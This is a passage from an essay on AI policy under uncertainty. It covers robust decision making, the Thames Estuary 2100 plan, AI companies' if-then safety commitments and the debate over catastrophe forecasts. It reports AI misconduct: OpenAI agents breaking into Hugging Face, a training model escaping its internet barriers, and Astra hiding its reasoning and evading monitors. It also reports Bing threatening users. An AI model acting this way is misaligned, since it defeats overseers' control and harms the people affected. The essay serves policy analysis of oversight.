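Calculating option value requires a forecast, which is often what people dispute. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a method, robust decision making, that starts from the policies instead. The parties first list candidate policies, the quantities they are unsure about and the results they would consider a failure. Analysts then simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for those quantities, without assigning a probability to any future. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which a policy fails, revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and run the simulations again.

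The payoff table gives a small example. Suppose the futures differ in whether the technology is dangerous and in the share of harm that safeguards prevent, from 50% to 100%. A policy fails if its regret is more than 80.

| Policy | Futures in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Proceed | All dangerous ones |
| Ban | All benign ones |
| Restrict | Dangerous ones in which safeguards prevent less than 92% of the harm |
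| Restrict, but ban if safeguards prove weaker than that | Benign ones with weak safeguards |

The last policy revises the third. It still fails in some futures, but its largest regret is 100, the benefit lost by banning something harmless, whereas simple restriction could have a regret of 500. The revision works only if the government can detect weak safeguards before the harm occurs. But people who disagree about whether the technology is dangerous may still agree on how to test a safeguard.

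Lempert and his colleagues applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. Policies that fixed the pace of environmental improvement in advance failed in many futures. A policy that set near-term goals but relaxed them if they proved too expensive did well in a much wider range of futures.

Analysts still choose the model, the futures and the definition of failure. If failure in the example meant a regret above 120, a ban would never fail. Analysts also decide how many simulations of each kind to run, so a policy that fails in 5% of them does not have a 5% chance of failing. Letting the parties add their own futures makes the results depend less on the analysts' choices. But extra simulations can't reveal a mechanism missing from the model, as the reactions behind the Antarctic ozone hole once were, and the parties can't add one that nobody has thought of.

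### The Thames plan

In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues published a method for planning a series of decisions, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal and work out which measures could replace it. They draw the possible sequences on a map that resembles a metro plan, choose first steps that keep several routes open, and decide which signs to monitor. They also set a trigger for each change of route, early enough for the next measure to be ready:

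$$\text{trigger} = \text{limit} - \text{rate of change} \times \text{time needed to respond}$$

Suppose a flood barrier can cope with a sea-level rise of 100 centimetres and would take 30 years to replace. If the sea is rising by 5 millimetres a year, work on its replacement has to start when the rise reaches 85 centimetres. At 15 millimetres a year, it has to start at 55 centimetres. People who expect a slow rise and people who expect a fast one can follow the same plan until the measurements show who is right, if they agree on the limit and keep measuring the rate.

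The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the surrounding area from tidal floods. London relies on river walls and on the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that has operated since 1982. The planners expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but they also considered an extreme case in which the highest water levels rose by 2.7 metres. They planned to maintain and raise the existing defences first, reserve land for later ones, and wait until towards the middle of the century to choose among larger options, such as a new barrier.

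The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, peak river flow, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. It reviews them every five years and the whole plan every ten. It updated the plan in 2023, after the first ten-year review. The sea was rising faster than before, and the agency brought forward the date for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the deadline for deciding what should replace the present barrier.

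The Thames Estuary 2100 plan's indicators can mislead in the short run. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because of heavy river flow. That is about the most closures engineers consider safe in a year, but the barrier closed only once the next winter. A rule based on a single winter would have triggered very expensive work too early, while one based on an average over decades might trigger it too late.

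The updated plan is good evidence that an agency can revise its dates when the measurements change, though the agency has yet to do most of the planned work. Its task is easier than regulating AI because the sea rises over decades, a single public body is in charge, and measuring the tides doesn't change how they behave.

### When the signal comes too late

Waiting may close off some options. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that the case for strong intervention can weaken as knowledge improves, because intervention stops working. For example, closing borders does the most good before a disease has spread, when people know least about it. Kolt and colleagues think the same could be true of AI, much as Collingridge's dilemma implies.

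A rival may also act during the delay. Suppose that restricting the technology now would keep an unsafe version off the market, but waiting for a perfect test leaves a chance *r* that a rival releases it without safeguards. At a 20% forecast of danger, such a release is worth −120. Waiting is then better than restricting only if

$$80(1-r) - 120r > 36$$

so *r* has to be below 22%.

Frequent testing leaves less time for a danger to go unnoticed, but it can make the tests worse. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between its main evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval led to rushed work. If a model can go from clearly safe to dangerous between two evaluations, no trigger, however carefully chosen, will give enough warning.

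Many policies do not state what would trigger a change. Kolt and colleagues examined four prominent sets of AI rules and found that each had ways to adapt, but none specified what information should lead to a change. They don't think this is necessarily a fault, since very detailed rules cannot anticipate every situation. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies set triggers in advance that automatically tighten controls or suspend a system, but he has not tested the proposal. Automatic triggers can misfire, as a barrier rule might if it were based on one bad winter. But if the decision is left to judgement, people who would lose from a halt can argue that it is too soon.

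### Anthropic's promise to pause

Several AI companies have adopted triggers of this kind, called if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or stop. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky argued that such promises could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away can accept the promise because it should impose little burden in the meantime. Karnofsky is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic, which he joined in 2025.

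Anthropic made an early promise of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The promise seems to have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest skills from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The company says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, which detect and block dangerous questions and answers. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. This is Anthropic's assessment of itself, though outsiders can confirm that the other policies exist.

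Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company applied the safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the results were too uncertain to make a strong case for action.

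On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later levels. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says the company cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

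Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety. It also publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. That is a weaker assurance than a promise to pause, because any company is free to pause.

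thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Anthropic can reply that it had always called the policy a living document and that it explained its reasons openly. But a policy can change without responding to evidence about the danger. The Thames planners moved their dates because the sea was rising faster. Anthropic relaxed its promise because of competition and politics, while its evidence about the danger was becoming less reassuring.

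Anthropic also acted on a forecast. It acknowledges in the new policy that a situation where one company pauses and careless ones continue "has not yet arisen", but it thought this likely enough to prepare for. The concern is reasonable, since waiting can be the worse choice if the chance of an unsafe release by a rival is high enough. But the company could have kept the promise and added an exception for that case.

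OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains such an exception. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, this rule favours caution, whereas Anthropic's new policy favours continuing because it requires evidence about rivals before the company has to delay.

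### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

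OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model, Astra, brought this promise into effect in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on the 7th, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI introduced stricter controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, while other work on the model continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required OpenAI to slow development, but the framework used the word "halt".

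OpenAI could answer that it had to halt only until it had specified the new safeguards, which it began to do at once. That reading makes the promise fairly weak, because a company can write a standard much faster than it can build and test the safeguards it requires. The framework also required Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development, which fits the decision to pause only the work that lacked them. The announcement outlines the new controls but gives no pass marks that an outsider could use to check them.

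The longer interruptions had more to do with accidents. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks to secure its systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold on 18 August. The company restarted it ten days later. In September, a model in training got past the barriers that kept it off the internet. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, says OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

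On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack on the computer running the browser. This evidence was clearer than Anthropic's evidence about biology, because researchers can test such an attack on their own machines but cannot safely test whether a model would help someone cause an epidemic.

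The evidence that the safeguards would work was less complete. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also placed tempting targets around some very difficult tasks. The previous model tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Despite these large improvements, Astra still failed to refuse about one forbidden request in 12, so OpenAI also relied on monitoring and restricted access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the extra checks might interrupt legitimate work.

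OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, was less likely to reveal incriminating information there, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI pointed out that Astra broke safety rules less often than the earlier model. But if a model can hide its reasoning, a lack of alarms is weaker evidence that it is behaving well.

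In 2025, the company had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but in mid-August it was still planning a revision. It therefore had to work out much of its response after the trigger had been reached, which setting a trigger in advance is meant to prevent. OpenAI's staff judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient, and a committee of its board oversaw them. The Environment Agency also judges its own plan, but unlike OpenAI, it has no financial interest in finding that a threshold hasn't been crossed.

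Speed was another weakness. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. Even if both targets were met, the software could keep running for up to an hour, long enough to do a great deal. By November the company could stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家, but someone still had to notice the problem and give the order.

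OpenAI has since relied less on noticing danger in time. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now thinks it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. This limits what a model can reach even if every test has failed to show that it is dangerous. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

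## What part should forecasts play in policy?

A policy that changes with the evidence still depends on forecasts. The Thames planners had to estimate how fast the sea would rise, and a government that waits for a safety test has to judge whether a rival will release the technology first. The dispute about AI is over whether governments should give any weight to more ambitious forecasts, such as 20% and 0.12%.

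### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore these probabilities. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act before seeing their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need an especially good justification for acting, because a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on openly releasing AI models would harm companies and users, who could fairly ask what the forecast behind it was based on.

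A forecaster could base an estimate on a reference class of similar past events, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none fits AI. They think animal extinctions, upheavals such as the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even plentiful data may be little help in estimating the risk of events far more extreme than any on record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended a trend from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that would kill everyone. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over 50 years, but only if the trend held for attacks millions of times deadlier than any in the data. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

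A forecaster could also rely on a theory. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, and they can use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when advanced AI will arrive by comparing computers with the human brain, but that comparison is irrelevant to whether people could control it.

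That leaves personal judgement as the basis for forecasts. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons the forecasters gave and found mostly speculation.

They argue that a good record does not solve the problem, because a forecaster can have one and still habitually exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with the logarithmic score that the first was better. This score penalises a forecaster by −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability they gave to what happened. With the Brier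 score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, it would take about a trillion.

These numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because the two imaginary forecasters agree about 99% of the events. Testers could ask only about rare events. Suppose someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened. The forecasts would look doubtful, because if they were accurate, the chance of that result would have been only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). So a few hundred questions could expose a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. But they couldn't distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

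Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and some people who work on AI safety have come to treat a high estimate as a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly set aside reasons why the forecasts might be too low, because they think the people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates, and those people rely on high ones.

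### Acting without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. A reader objected in a comment on their essay that if nobody can forecast this risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own prediction either.

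Vague words can hide a disagreement. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* quotes an account that the man who wrote those words meant odds of three to one against. Kennedy never heard those odds and approved the invasion, which failed. But people can misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

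Numbers also make it easier to see when opinion is changing. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast reached 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while some newspaper commentators were still saying Russia would not invade.

A government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. In the earlier payoff example, a government that decides by expected value and allows the technology is acting as if the chance of danger were below 4.1%.

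Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. With no risk, restricting is worth 60 and proceeding is worth 100, so under their rule the government would proceed. If the 20% forecast were right, proceeding would lose 156 units of expected value.

The best argument against restricting a technology because of a disputed forecast is that governments should weigh freedom as well as expected value. But people who would be exposed to the danger could use the same principle, because reasonable people can also reject the belief that the technology is safe enough to release. Whether the government restricts the technology or not, it imposes somebody's disputed forecast on others.

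### How far ahead can people forecast?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Forecasters also need discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who always gives the long-run average may be well calibrated but have no discrimination.

Professional forecasts of American recessions come close to this. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports that they are reasonably well calibrated at every range, but that forecasts made a year ahead barely show which quarters will be bad. Open Philanthropy describes a similar limit in the Good Judgment Project, the research that identified the superforecasters. About 375 days ahead, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters still did substantially better, and about as well as they did at 125 days.

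*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, a 2018 assessment, cites an earlier study by Fye and colleagues in which 38–39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead were successful, compared with 14% of those for longer periods. A forecast counted as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, which is three years for a ten-year forecast.

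Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up using this method and was disappointed. For example, someone forecast in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the researchers marked the forecast as wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Past forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, which makes it hard to learn much from their forecasts.

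Psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a better set. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and generalists which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The table, from their commentary *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), gives the chance that forecasters rated an event that happened as more likely than one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

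| Topic | Forecasters | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New nuclear powers | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | Both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

People can forecast some things decades ahead, and specialists can be better at it than generalists. On average, the specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India each a 71% to 75% chance of becoming declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and all three did. They gave Japan and South Korea 5%. Their largest error was giving Iran 52%.

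The scores rest on little evidence. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly, only three countries changed their nuclear status, and there were four specialists on this topic in 1988 and eleven in 1997. According to the commentary, a government that acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of new nuclear powers, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But only Pakistan became a nuclear power within five years of a forecast, so the 82% probably means that nine of the eleven specialists in 1997 gave it at least a 30% chance of doing so.

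The forecasts of nuclear war are more relevant to catastrophes. In 1997 the specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the generalists put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a sudden disaster will discredit the best forecasters whenever they were more dismissive of it than everyone else. Until then, each year without the disaster improves the record of whoever gave it the lowest probability.

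These results also make it harder to decide whom to trust. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an analysis of science policy, favors superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe over those of specialists, partly because alarming estimates have been too high before. The upper end of one set implied 5.4 attacks over a period in which there was apparently one. Narayanan and Kapoor would also choose the superforecasters if they had to choose. But Tetlock's specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons, and neither group had a clear advantage in the 2022 tournament.

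Daniel Treisman, who commented on Tetlock's study, thinks that expertise helps most when causes are regular but not obvious. A country needs a few identifiable things to build a nuclear bomb, including the technology and a government that wants one, while borders change for many local reasons. Nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe would be more like the spread of nuclear weapons or a change of borders.

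### Two ways to combine forecasts

An official who receives forecasts of 20% and 0.12% may want to combine them into a single number. Their ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%. These results fall on opposite sides of the 4.1% threshold, so the policy depends on which average the official uses.

| Method | Combined forecast | Value of proceeding | Value of restricting |
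|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10% | −11 | 48 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 81 | 58 |

The better way to combine the forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them has the right view of the world, and the official thinks each is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability require the ordinary average. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are reading the same evidence and their errors tend to multiply or divide the odds by some factor, because it lets such errors cancel.

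Neither method is right if the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start from a base rate of 10%, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 20%. Someone who had seen both pieces would say 36%, which is higher than either forecast.

The forecasters of 2023 seemed to disagree because they had different views of how the world works, which favours the ordinary average. Hidden evidence was probably not the cause, since they had exchanged arguments for weeks. The official can still consider one view more likely than the other. Restriction is the better choice if the 20% forecast gets more than about a fifth of the weight with the ordinary average, or about two-thirds with the geometric mean.

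Under either method, a forecaster can also gain influence by exaggerating. If the sceptic said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the ordinary average would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall to about 0.17%. A single forecast of zero would bring it to zero. If the worried person said 40% instead of 20%, the ordinary average would double, while the geometric mean would rise only to 2.8%.

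Tetlock and colleagues compared the ordinary average of forecasts with a more complex method that allows for forecasters having different information. Both beat most individual forecasters. The complex method did best for forecasts 5 and 10 years ahead, and the ordinary average was slightly better at 25 years, perhaps because specialised knowledge is less useful over that long a period. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that combining forecasts cannot remove a bias that most forecasters share.

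### What forecasts are good for

Setting priorities requires fairly accurate forecasts. A government dividing its money among the risks from pandemics, asteroids and AI needs to compare their probabilities, and a tenfold error in one of them could change the ranking.

A forecast used as a trigger only has to be on the correct side of a threshold, and people can check it sooner if the event is nearer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind, for example about AI's economic effects. But it is hard to find an event that is both precise and important. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined human intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

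Officials often need to know what would change a probability. Paul Poast, another commentator on Tetlock's study, argues that it is more useful to know how sanctions or the threat of an attack would affect Iran's chance of getting the bomb than to know that the chance is 30%. Forecasts made for several possible policies can provide this information. They can also make scenarios more useful by showing which choices lead towards the worst ones.

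Written forecasts also let people see later who was right, if the scoring rule suits the danger. Suppose one person gave a disaster a 1% chance, another gave it 10%, and it happened. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81, which are both bad and fairly close. Their logarithmic penalties would be 4.6 and 2.3, one twice the other. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for cataclysms because it gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss such events.

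Some officials already practise forecasting. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a tournament in which British civil servants, diplomats and intelligence staff forecast geopolitical events anonymously and discuss one another's reasoning. The tournament is meant to improve long-range forecasts of events that officials neglect while they deal with the latest crisis.

Two official documents from 2026 also rely on forecasts but express them in words. The American policy on dangerous pathogen research depends on whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls several paths for AI plausible. A scientist and a regulator could read "substantial" as differently as Kennedy and his military advisers read "fair chance".

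### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1963 Kennedy projected that 25 or more countries might acquire nuclear weapons. Sixty years later, nine had them. He may have overlooked the domestic politics and international pressure that discourage governments from building the bomb. But alarm at the forecast may also have created some of that pressure, and so helped to prevent the spread he projected.

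A forecast about a rival can have the opposite effect. Fear of a German bomb, which never came close to existing, helped motivate the American one. Similarly, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause partly because it expected careless competitors to continue. If several companies expect this of one another and all continue, each will have helped make the others' forecasts come true.

Sometimes no single published forecast can be right. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster without precautions and a 1% chance with them, and the government takes precautions whenever the official forecast is above 4.1%. If the forecaster announces 20%, the government acts and the true chance becomes 1%, but if the forecaster announces 1%, the government does nothing and the true chance is 20%. The forecaster can avoid this by announcing both numbers and the condition for each.

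Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that anyone can estimate the danger from AI by assuming that nobody takes precautions. Scientists can do this for an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean. This is a good objection to giving a single probability of catastrophe, but it is less of a problem for a forecast that compares two definite policies, such as requiring independent safety tests and not requiring them.

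Narayanan and Kapoor expect future forecasters to start from the published results of the 2022 tournament and adjust them only slightly. Estimates could then converge without any new evidence, and officials might mistake this for growing agreement among experts.

### How much evidence should a costly rule need?

Some people want to wait for evidence of harm instead of relying on speculative forecasts. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued the same year that policies involving major government commitments should meet a high standard of evidence. They have a point, since a mistaken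 rule can be expensive and hard to remove.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a standard favours delay. A standard of proof works like a decision threshold. If the government in the payoff example restricted the technology only when it was 95% sure of danger, it would allow the technology to proceed at 50%, even though the expected value at that probability is −450 for proceeding and 0 for restricting.

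Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, fixed the problem when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, but never published a report on the causes. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many work for or receive money from the companies that regulation would affect. A clean record can also mislead, since the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

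The tobacco and fossil fuel industries once called for more research as a way to postpone regulation, and Casper and colleagues see a similar danger with AI. They report that five members of Bommasani's group did not disclose in the article that they had ties to AI companies. According to a note added later, several authors had other affiliations, which it did not list. These ties are a reason to read the group's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong, and people without such ties also argue the same thing.

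Most usefully, their reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

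They list 15 goals for such rules, such as requiring developers to register their most advanced systems and to report on risks, security and serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully or partly adopted 14 of them, while Britain had adopted only one, the creation of a government institute that studies AI.

Both sides of the 2023 exercise could support a rule of this kind if it cost little enough. In the payoff example, evidence that always revealed whether the technology was dangerous would be worth 44 units to the person who forecasts 20% and 1.2 to the one who forecasts 0.12%. Evidence that revealed only half of dangerous technologies would be worth about 6 units to the first and 0.6 to the second. A reporting rule that cost less than 0.6 units would therefore benefit society on either forecast, without any need to average them. It would also pass a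 test close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, since it would be worthwhile even if the risk was very small.

Casper and colleagues call the costs of registration practically negligible. This may be optimistic, because paperwork takes staff time and might burden a small company more than a large one. They also acknowledge that reports could lead to stricter rules later, but answer that officials would still have to decide whether the evidence justified those rules.

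More seriously, developers may have reasons not to look for dangers. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a possible fault can become evidence in a lawsuit. If companies can choose what to record, the one that records the least may look the safest. Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to document risks and give regulators the full documents, which courts could compare with those of other companies.

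They complained that Bommasani's group had set only vague goals, such as listing risks and possible policies. Members of that group have since made more specific proposals, which overlap with the 15 goals. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to disclose their safety practices to the public, and collect reports of harm once people are using the systems. They also want legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith, because companies' terms of service often forbid the techniques needed to find a model's weaknesses.

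They also want governments to strengthen defences that would be useful with or without AI. Better software security would stop some hackers, whether or not they use AI, and checks on suppliers of biological materials would make it harder for anyone to build a weapon. A government can justify such measures by pointing to dangers it has already observed, without forecasting how capable AI will become, though it would still need a forecast to decide whether the measures were enough.
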